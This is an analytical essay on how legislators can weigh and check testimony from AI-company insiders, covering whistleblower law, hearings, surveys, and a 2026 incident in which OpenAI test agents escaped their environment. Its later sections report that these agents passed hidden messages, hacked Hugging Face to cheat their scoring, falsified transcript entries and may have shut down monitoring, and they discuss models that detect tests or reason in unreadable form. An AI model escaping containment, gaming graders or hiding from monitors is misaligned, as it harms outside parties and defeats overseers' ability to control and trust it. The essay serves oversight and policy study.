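Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each one who is alarmed about its work has a 10% chance of saying so in public. If 1% of the staff are alarmed, that makes 30 people. The chance that all 30 keep quiet is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the public has a 96% chance of hearing at least one warning. If 20% are alarmed, a warning is practically certain, but that makes it only about 1.04 times as likely as in the first case. A legislator who knows only that someone at the company has raised the alarm has therefore learned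 almost nothing about how many of that person's colleagues agree.

The number of people who speak out is much better evidence, but only if the legislator has some idea how hard it is to speak out. The table shows how many warnings she should expect, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

| Staff who are alarmed | If 1 in 10 of them speaks | If 1 in 200 of them speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (1%) | 3 (96%) | 0.15 (14%) |
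| 150 (5%) | 15 (over 99%) | 0.75 (53%) |
| 600 (20%) | 60 (over 99%) | 3 (95%) |

Three warnings could come from a company where 30 people are alarmed and talking is easy, or from one where 600 are alarmed and talking is ruinous. Silence is just as ambiguous, because it is reassuring when talking is easy but means much less when it is ruinous.

Selection also affects how much a warning about a particular model should count. The engineer in the earlier example had an 80% chance of reporting a real danger and a 20% chance of raising a false alarm, so a warning from that engineer raised a member's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 17%. That increase is correct if the member chose the engineer before knowing what the engineer would say. But suppose the company has twenty such engineers, whose errors are independent, and she hears from whichever of them comes forward with a warning.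 Even if the model is safe, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will raise a false alarm, so her estimate should stay at about 5%. If she asked all twenty, her estimate should rise to 93% if twelve warned her, but stay at 5% if only ten did.

Companies can select reassuring witnesses in the same way. Even if 90% of a company's 3,000 staff were alarmed, management could choose a spokesman from the other 300, and he could sincerely testify that he sees nothing to worry about.

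This selection problem is worst for opinions. An employee with a log of a failed safeguard has good evidence that it failed, even if many of his colleagues disagree with him about the future. But he may have picked the worst log out of a thousand, so legislators have reason to ask how many others he looked at.

### Who joins and who leaves

People who think AI is overrated, or that building it is unforgivable, seldom go to work at OpenAI. Most of those who join must already expect the technology to be powerful and feel able to work on it with a clear conscience. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had published his forecast of rapid progress before OpenAI hired him. So if nearly everyone at a company expects superhuman AI soon, the reason may be what they have seen there, or that people with other views never wanted the job.

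It is harder to guess how recruitment affects beliefs about danger. Some people join because the work is exciting, others because it frightens them and they hope to make it safer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put more emphasis on safety, and such a company will attract worried people whether or not its models turn out to be dangerous. This is a reason to be careful about treating the alarm its staff expressed in September 2026 as evidence of danger, although it doesn't weaken the arguments they gave.

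When alarmed employees leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, the people who leave can give a much more distorted picture of staff opinion than the people who stay. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 employees are alarmed, and in one year 20% of the alarmed leave compared with 10% of everyone else. The leavers would include 60 alarmed people and 270 others, so 18% of them would be alarmed, nearly double the true share of 10%. Among those who stay, the share would fall only to 9%. The distortion grows if the alarmed leavers talk to reporters and the others don't. An old team can also become misleadingly calm. If the same rates continued for five years and the company hired nobody, the alarmed share of the remaining staff would fall to about 6%.

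### What keeps people quiet

Former employees are also easier to hear from because they have less to lose, but leaving can be expensive too. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked by refusing at nearly $2 million. By his own account, that was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, so he did not lose the money. That hardly weakens his refusal as evidence of sincerity, because he expected the loss when he refused.

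The case matters more for what it shows about the people who stayed silent. Vox, which broke the story, reported that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it, so an outsider could not tell a former employee who was content from one who had signed. Few people can risk most of their savings to speak freely, and a researcher whose visa depends on her job may also lose her right to stay in the country.

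In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that their confidentiality terms were too broad to let them speak about the risks, and that ordinary whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking, did little to protect those who warned of dangers that were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public if that process failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

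A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has punished someone for speaking. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. It said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody outside the company could prove that the firing was retaliation.

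In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI says the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for speaking up about safety. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared and why that was a firing offence.

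Both accounts could be partly true, since a company and its staff can honestly disagree about what is confidential. Disappearing messages prove little, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they may also have erased the best evidence. Whichever account is right, employees still at OpenAI can see that they might lose their jobs for talking privately to an outside safety researcher. If Congress hears less from OpenAI's staff in 2027, it should not take that as a sign that they are more satisfied with the company.

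Some warnings stay inside the company. According to the same House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. This was months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI replied to an earlier letter from Congress in August, it did not mention these warnings. The legislators therefore didn't know that these two well-placed witnesses existed.

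### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

AI has produced too few cases to show what usually happens to people who speak out, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from other fields, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties with a mid-level or senior job at a large organisation.

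At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have had moral reasons for speaking, and at least ten had a grudge, so at least six had both. Evidence that a former employee resents a company therefore doesn't show that he had no moral reasons for speaking. Money played a part in eight cases, though few of the whistleblowers could have received a reward.

Organisations retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers, and possibly 20. At least eight suffered harassment, six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. Speaking out damaged 13 to 17 careers and helped five to nine. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 25 eventually went outside it. At least 12 hesitated partly because they doubted that anyone would act.

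Beri and Baker acknowledge a selection problem in their sample, which contains only well-known people whose reports had some effect. Retaliation makes a better news story, so it may be less common among whistleblowers in general, but it could also be more common among people whom nobody believed. Moral motives are even harder to measure, because both whistleblowers and sympathetic journalists like to report them. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at colleagues who had the same information and kept quiet. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered.

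It is uncertain how well any of this applies to AI. Researchers at the leading companies are often younger and far better paid, and they work in a small field where most people know each other. Beri and Baker think this gives them more to lose by speaking, and recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10–30%. It received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, so a reward attracts many useless tips. But since a false tip should earn nothing, the reward mostly encourages people who have information investigators can use.

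### What the law protects

Rewards and legal protections change who speaks, and the present rules favour some kinds of testimony over others. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues, who openly argue for reform, explain that federal law usually protects private employees only if they report a particular type of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI don't qualify.

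California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, goes further by letting certain employees report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something worrying may have no protection under it. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a city council or a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony to any public body holding a hearing, but only if the employee reasonably believes that someone has broken a law.

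New York's labour law is broader. It covers any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and elected local bodies are among those an employee may inform. That would help someone in Manhattan who wanted to testify to the City Council, but OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and if a whistleblower is penalized after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. A rule like this would have changed the dispute over the executive OpenAI fired in January. But the directive covers only reports of suspected breaches, and it protects people who go straight to the public only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger.

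Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers across the United States and broaden it to include threats to national security. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical text, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by August.

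Even this standard has a gap, which legislators may not want to close. The word "specific" would probably cover an employee who reports that a model can escape its test environment, but it might not cover one who says that the whole industry is gambling with human life. Such a law would encourage testimony that a committee can check more than it would encourage the sweeping forecasts that get into the news. It also can't do much about a reputation for disloyalty, which in an industry this small may hurt an employee more than losing the job.

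### Whom a committee calls

People willing to speak still need an invitation. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter were federal officials, about 9% came from corporations and 8% from think tanks and universities. The minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but otherwise the chair makes the final decision on who appears.

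House committees called more witnesses, and a more varied set, when a hearing was about a specific bill. Trade associations, labour unions and membership groups made up a larger share of the witnesses at those hearings, while officials, researchers and companies made up a larger share when there was no bill. Ban and colleagues think that committees learn about a subject first and then, once the chair has a position, gather political support for it. Another explanation is that a bill brings out whichever groups it would affect. Under either explanation, a legislator who wants to find out what is true will probably do better at a hearing held before a bill is drafted.

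Party interests also affect who is invited. When the president belonged to the other party, the share of officials among House witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about two points. After Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most cut their invitations to researchers by at least 24%. Two committees are a small sample, but the result makes sense, because staff need to know a field to find experts who aren't already famous. A committee without such staff is likely to call AI researchers who are already in the news.

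Ban and colleagues also tried to measure how analytical the testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and evidence. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), officials used about 32 more of these words than ordinary citizens did. The difference is small, and a witness can use analytical words and still be wrong. In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, they add that testimony became less analytical as committees became more polarised, and more analytical when more members attended and spoke.

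None of their 18 witness types is for former insiders. They classified people by affiliation, so a researcher who left OpenAI for a nonprofit would count as a nonprofit witness, and the data can't show how often such people testify. But invitations have consequences. The book quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal telling witnesses in September 2023 that he could go through his plan for AI legislation and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others".

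### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council met as a single committee for the first time since 2022 to consider ten bills and the risks of AI. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over ten hours. The main witnesses came to testify in quite different ways.

The Speaker, Julie Menin, had written to five companies in mid-September. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that Meta agreed, while Google and Anthropic declined. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four companies. The day before the subpoenas were due, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify, and Anthropic agreed late that night. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not answer the requests to appear and stayed away from the hearing even after Menin subpoenaed it. It testified at a follow-up hearing later that month, when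 Menin called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

Among the former insiders, Jacob Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person, at Menin's request. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena, as Stan (2026) notes in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Both may still have been willing witnesses, since Turner had published an essay in July about why he left Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo has been warning about AI for years. A subpoena can help a willing witness, because a confidentiality agreement generally can't stop someone from giving testimony that the law compels. The subpoenas are therefore weak evidence about either man's sincerity.

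It also did nothing about selection. The council used its power on two people whose views it could already read online, and all three of these former insiders thought that humanity was in serious danger. Menin, who chose the witnesses, was also sponsoring some of the bills. She said before the hearing that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). She also invited any current or former employee to come forward, on the record or confidentially, but only those who want to talk will respond.

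The companies chose their own representatives, and most chose policy staff. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, and AI policy executives from Google and Meta. Only Anthropic sent someone who runs tests on models, Logan Graham.

This limited what the council could learn. Kokotajlo told it that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", as Gioino reports, and that OpenAI had taken days to find out. Both are serious claims about events inside a company he had left two years earlier. The engineers supposed to be watching those agents would know whether he was right and what went wrong, but none of them was among the witnesses named in advance.

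Instead, Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk" of the worst case. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that developers should train only models that they can make an "extremely strong case" for keeping under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). That seems unfair, because nobody has a reliable number, and a confident one would have been worse. It would have been better to ask who at OpenAI had written the case for keeping its latest model under human control, and to call that person next.

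A committee can avoid much of this by choosing witnesses for their jobs instead of their opinions. It could ask a company to send whoever led the last safety test before a release, or whoever was on duty when the monitoring failed. The committee would not know in advance whether that person was worried, so it would learn more from the testimony.

### Asking people who did not volunteer

A survey can also count the people who are not alarmed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Serious concern therefore extends beyond a few people who resign in public, though the median estimate is far below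 Turner's one in three for an AI takeover.

Only about 15% of the people invited took part. Suppose that 40% of those who answer a survey like this say they are seriously worried. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the people who didn't answer are worried, to 91%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is believable, but both are mathematically possible. With a 90% response rate, the range would be only 36% to 46%. Grace and her colleagues paid participants and said little about the survey's content in the invitation, so that worried researchers would not be especially likely to accept. This helps, but researchers who like thinking about the future may still have been more likely to answer.

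The wording of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents were asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the difference shows how tentative these estimates are. Most respondents were also not insiders in the sense that matters here, because publishing a paper does not give someone knowledge of how unreleased models behave.

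That requires a survey of the companies' own staff. If the company runs it, employees may doubt that it is anonymous, and management can choose the questions and decide whether to publish the answers. Even if a survey finds that employees expect far more from AI than the general public does, they may have formed that view at work or already held it when they applied. The way to separate the two is to question people in their first week and again a year or two later. A change of mind over that time would be a much better sign of what people learn from inside access, provided that the survey also followed up those who had left.

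Questions about events would be even more useful. Coxon told the New York council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He could be describing the whole industry or only the few teams he knew. If three hundred engineers, chosen at random, each reported how much AI-written code they approved last week and how much of it they had read, legislators would know whether his account was typical.

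Interviews can reveal problems a questionnaire misses. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own safety rules, partly by talking to staff. They note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, which is likely if a manager picks the interviewees or can work out who said what. The reviewer should therefore choose whom to interview and publish how many people refused, along with what the others said.

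## Claims that outsiders cannot check

An engineer whom a committee picked at random could still make claims that nobody outside her company can check. Suppose she says that a model escaped from its test environment last spring and that its successor will do worse. Any of four obstacles might stand in the way:

- The evidence is secret. The company has a log of the escape and won't show it.
- The evidence no longer exists. The system overwrote the log a week later, or never made one.
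- No accepted test exists. Everyone can read the log, but experts disagree about how to tell whether the model would escape again.
- The claim concerns the future. Nobody can yet observe what the successor will do.

If a claim rests on a log that a company keeps secret, a legislature can order the company to produce it. If the log has been lost, someone else may have a copy, and the legislature can require companies to keep such records in future. If no accepted test exists for a claim, the legislature can fund research to develop one, though this may take years and fail. A forecast can't be checked until its date, so until then a committee can only record it and check the present facts behind it.

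All four obstacles came up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### How the facts came out

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It ran copies of them as *agents*, which act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls this the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

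The public learned about the incident in stages, and almost every stage made it look bigger. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion that it suspected an AI agent had carried out. Hugging Face did not learn whose agent it was until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. In early August, its executives told a security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages since May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August. Researchers with no access to the company then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, according to Senator Blumenthal's letter to Sam Altman (2026).

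OpenAI makes several admissions in its technical report. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the company found that agents had taken control of part of its research systems. It shut that part down and made repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The events that led to the break-in started the next day, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

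OpenAI also admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board. If a committee had asked one of them at the time whether agents were secretly coordinating, that leader could honestly have said no.

Anonymous insiders had already made some of these claims. In July, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's dates fit that account, since it detected the activity three days after Hugging Face's announcement. An employee told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before, and the August report confirmed that this had happened in May. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* also mentions reports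 that models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests, but these remain unconfirmed.

The warnings from two employees, which executives reportedly set aside to ship models on time, are better documented. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) relied on emails its reporters had seen, so the warnings almost certainly exist. The employees themselves say the company then added no security measures, in a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A committee could settle much of this by asking for the emails, the replies and records of any change to the monitoring in the following month. It would be harder to establish that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's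 existing tools did raise alerts and the tests still went ahead.

### What METR established, and on whose terms

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate at its offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

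The obvious worry is that OpenAI chose the evidence. On METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded what an agent did and wrote while reasoning. METR complained that the set was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that these covered a bit over 90% of those agents' activity.

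This is a good check because removing the worst transcripts would have left messages with no author. It would fail only if OpenAI had also removed the matching messages, and there is no sign that it did.

Other evidence was missing because resets during the tests had wiped parts of most transcripts. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of transcripts, though every case METR found was a small and obvious trial. OpenAI had shut down and blocked access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not question or rerun it.

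Nobody could read more than a thousand enormous transcripts in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the second model in the attack. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

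OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, limiting it to 26 June through 13 July and to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add. METR could not examine the earlier message boards, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of the company's safeguards, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

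People describe this arrangement very differently. Representative Casar (2026) told Altman that "hand-picked investigators" had received "six days of supervised access". METR thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and for twice inviting the researchers back. These descriptions are compatible, since a company can be generous to investigators while setting the limits on their access.

METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but legislators should probably trust the report's counts more than its tone.

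In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim in tampering with records was to fool the software that they thought would score them, never to fool people. Some readers have read more than this into the report. Casar wrote that agents had tried to alter records "to avoid detection", and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) describes them as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. The difference matters because cheating a grader is a common fault in AI training, while deliberately hiding from human overseers would be closer to what people who fear an AI takeover have in mind. METR's evidence does not rule out that the agents were hiding from people. METR worried that its AI assistants were too charitable to the agents, and a record falsified to fool software also misleads any person who reads it.

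### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Five witnesses testified under oath to Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Daniel Kokotajlo, the law professor Paul Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company. None of them worked at OpenAI when the break-in happened. Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined.

Painter gave METR's main findings and told the senators that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the test. He runs METR but was not one of the three researchers who went to OpenAI, so he was reporting his colleagues' work. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, but METR's report puts the number at "tens of thousands".

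That looks like a slip, but it affects how common the behaviour seems. If OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, 12% of them joined the message board. If it launched 20,000 or more, the share was at most 6%. Neither figure measures how willing the agents were to misbehave, because most of them may never have come across the board. Among those already using it, nearly all joined the attack. A senator deciding how worried to be would have needed all three numbers, which staff could have found in the published report in a few minutes.

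Hobbhahn testified about whether people can still follow a model's reasoning. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. Transcripts could confirm this observation. He also said that nobody has a reliable technical way to monitor such reasoning, which makes this an example of a missing test. He thought that training another model to translate it would be "very brittle".

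Kokotajlo argued that models increasingly know when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon be almost no evidence of how they would behave in a new situation. He quoted an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who wrote that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If this is right, reassuring test results are weaker evidence, but Selsam's warning is also hard to refute, because a model that behaved perfectly in every test would fit it as well as one that misbehaved. A committee could ask Kokotajlo and Selsam what result would make them less worried, and treat the claim as much weaker evidence if they have no answer.

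Kokotajlo also complained that there had been several groups of rogue agents and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one. He left the company in 2024 and probably knew about these incidents from the published reports. But the reports support him, since OpenAI itself described the earlier message boards and the attack on its own infrastructure.

Ohm testified about law, so any competent lawyer can check his claims. He thought negligence and product liability law might already apply, but that criminal hacking laws were a poor fit because they usually require proof of human intent. Liu reports that Gaudette told the senators about a hacker who had targeted a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the hacker towards the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A committee can ask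 the utility about the attack without any AI developer's consent.

By the end of October 2026, the main claims about the incident stood like this:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Confirmed | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR |
| About 700 agents took part | Confirmed | METR's analysis of records from OpenAI |
| OpenAI missed early warning signs | Confirmed | OpenAI's own report |
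| Two employees had warned executives about monitoring | Confirmed | Emails seen by The New York Times |
| Executives did nothing about the warnings | Contested | The employees' word against OpenAI's general denial |
| Agents were hiding from people | Contested | METR found that they aimed to fool the scoring software |
| Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Not independently examined | OpenAI's report; outside METR's scope |
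| OpenAI knew about the German website by June | Unexamined | Outside researchers' inference |
| Models shut down monitoring in earlier tests | Unexamined | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| People may not notice a more capable group of agents | Not yet checkable | Kokotajlo's forecast |

Most of the confirmed claims are about events that left records with more than one organisation. Hugging Face, for example, had its own evidence of the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. The unexamined claims are about events that happened only inside OpenAI, or about what people there knew.

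### What each way of checking can confirm

**Document demands** are best for finding out who knew what, and when. In this case Congress relied on letters, which lack the force of a subpoena. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI for information and logs on 10 August. The company replied on 31 August by pointing to material that it and others had already published. Two days later Casar listed nine groups of questions that the company had not answered, including how many times models had reached the internet without permission and whether anyone or anything had disconnected the monitoring in earlier tests. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley then sent 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October. Hawley also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report, according to Mills.

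A company can answer a broad request with many documents that it doesn't mind sharing. It would find it much harder to evade a request for the record of the 27 June alert, the name of whoever advised that the test could continue, and the messages that person sent that day. But documents can't show what nobody wrote down, and they rarely settle how a model will behave in the future.

Closed or classified sessions let a company show evidence that would be dangerous to publish. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing ten days after it took responsibility. But a briefing is only more testimony unless members or their staff see the records themselves, and even seeing the records may not help much. Before the October 2002 vote on the Iraq war, members of Congress could read a classified intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. Few read the full version, and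 its main conclusions turned out to be wrong.

**Outside evaluation** can confirm what happened if the evaluator gets enough data, as METR's counts show. It can also test a company's reassurances. Constantin reports that in late October OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitoring system, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This does not show that the system works well, because a system that flagged everything would have done the same, and OpenAI built this one after it knew what the attack looked like. An evaluator could count the system's false alarms on a few thousand ordinary transcripts, then test it on other escapes that its designers had not studied.

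METR wants much more access than it had in August. It has counted 44 cases in which big developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. This would help explain why the agents behaved as they did, which reading transcripts mostly can't do.

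Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can confirm that a model is able to do something. If a model breaks into a simulated network, nobody has to rely on the developer's claim that it can. A failure is less informative, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing power, or may have behaved differently because it could tell that it was in a test. An institute also cannot learn from testing a model whether executives ignored a warning.

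A government that tests models only before release might never see those that companies use only internally. OpenAI, for example, calls the model behind most of the July attack a research prototype that it never meant to release. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the voluntary American testing scheme to models used only internally. A bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

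**An independent investigator with legal powers** would be the best way to find out what happened in an incident like this one. According to Common Dreams' summary of their *Guardian* article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that everyone who examined the break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence and question employees, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records. Requiring AI developers to preserve evidence in a similar way would solve much of the problem of lost evidence, but only for incidents after the law took effect.

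Even a subpoena would not help if the system never produced a record. In his letter, Blumenthal notes that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers feared its design would make a repeat of METR's investigation harder. METR learned why the agents attacked from reading their chains of thought. If later models do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read, a subpoena will produce a record of what they did but much less about why. Following Hobbhahn's advice to preserve readable reasoning would also help keep future claims checkable, but a legislature would have to act on it before the next incident.

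**Technical staff** working for the legislature make every other method work better, though they can't see inside a company by themselves. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from the 1970s until 1995. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter, who had access to classified studies, concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office had other experts review it and stood by it.

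Carter could usefully check whether the physics and engineering that the system's supporters relied on held up, even though he could not check whether the system would work in 2010. Staff with similar skills could do the same for a forecast about AI. They would also know that "the model passed its alignment evaluations" means little until someone explains what the evaluations measure.

### What checking costs

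Companies have real secrets to protect. OpenAI redacted details of how it had trained its main model and some figures about the transcripts, both of which a competitor would probably have found useful. Casar's letter criticised OpenAI for failing to "release the logs", but they record how the agents broke in and which stolen passwords they used, so publishing them in full could have helped future attackers. It would be safer for a few cleared staff to read the logs at the company and report what they found.

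A larger problem is that the present system depends on the developer's goodwill. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not obliged to publish so much detail. OpenAI also gave outside researchers access voluntarily. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, and that even if it met them, those states' laws would require little more than a summary. An evaluator that needs the developer's invitation to the next investigation has a reason to soften its criticism in this one, as METR acknowledged.

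Legal compulsion would fix that, but it could make companies less candid. The day before the Senate hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in. A company that expects lawsuits has good reason to write down and publish less. American aviation law partly addresses this by keeping the safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that companies can help explain a crash without having the report used against them. The drawback is that victims have to prove some things again.

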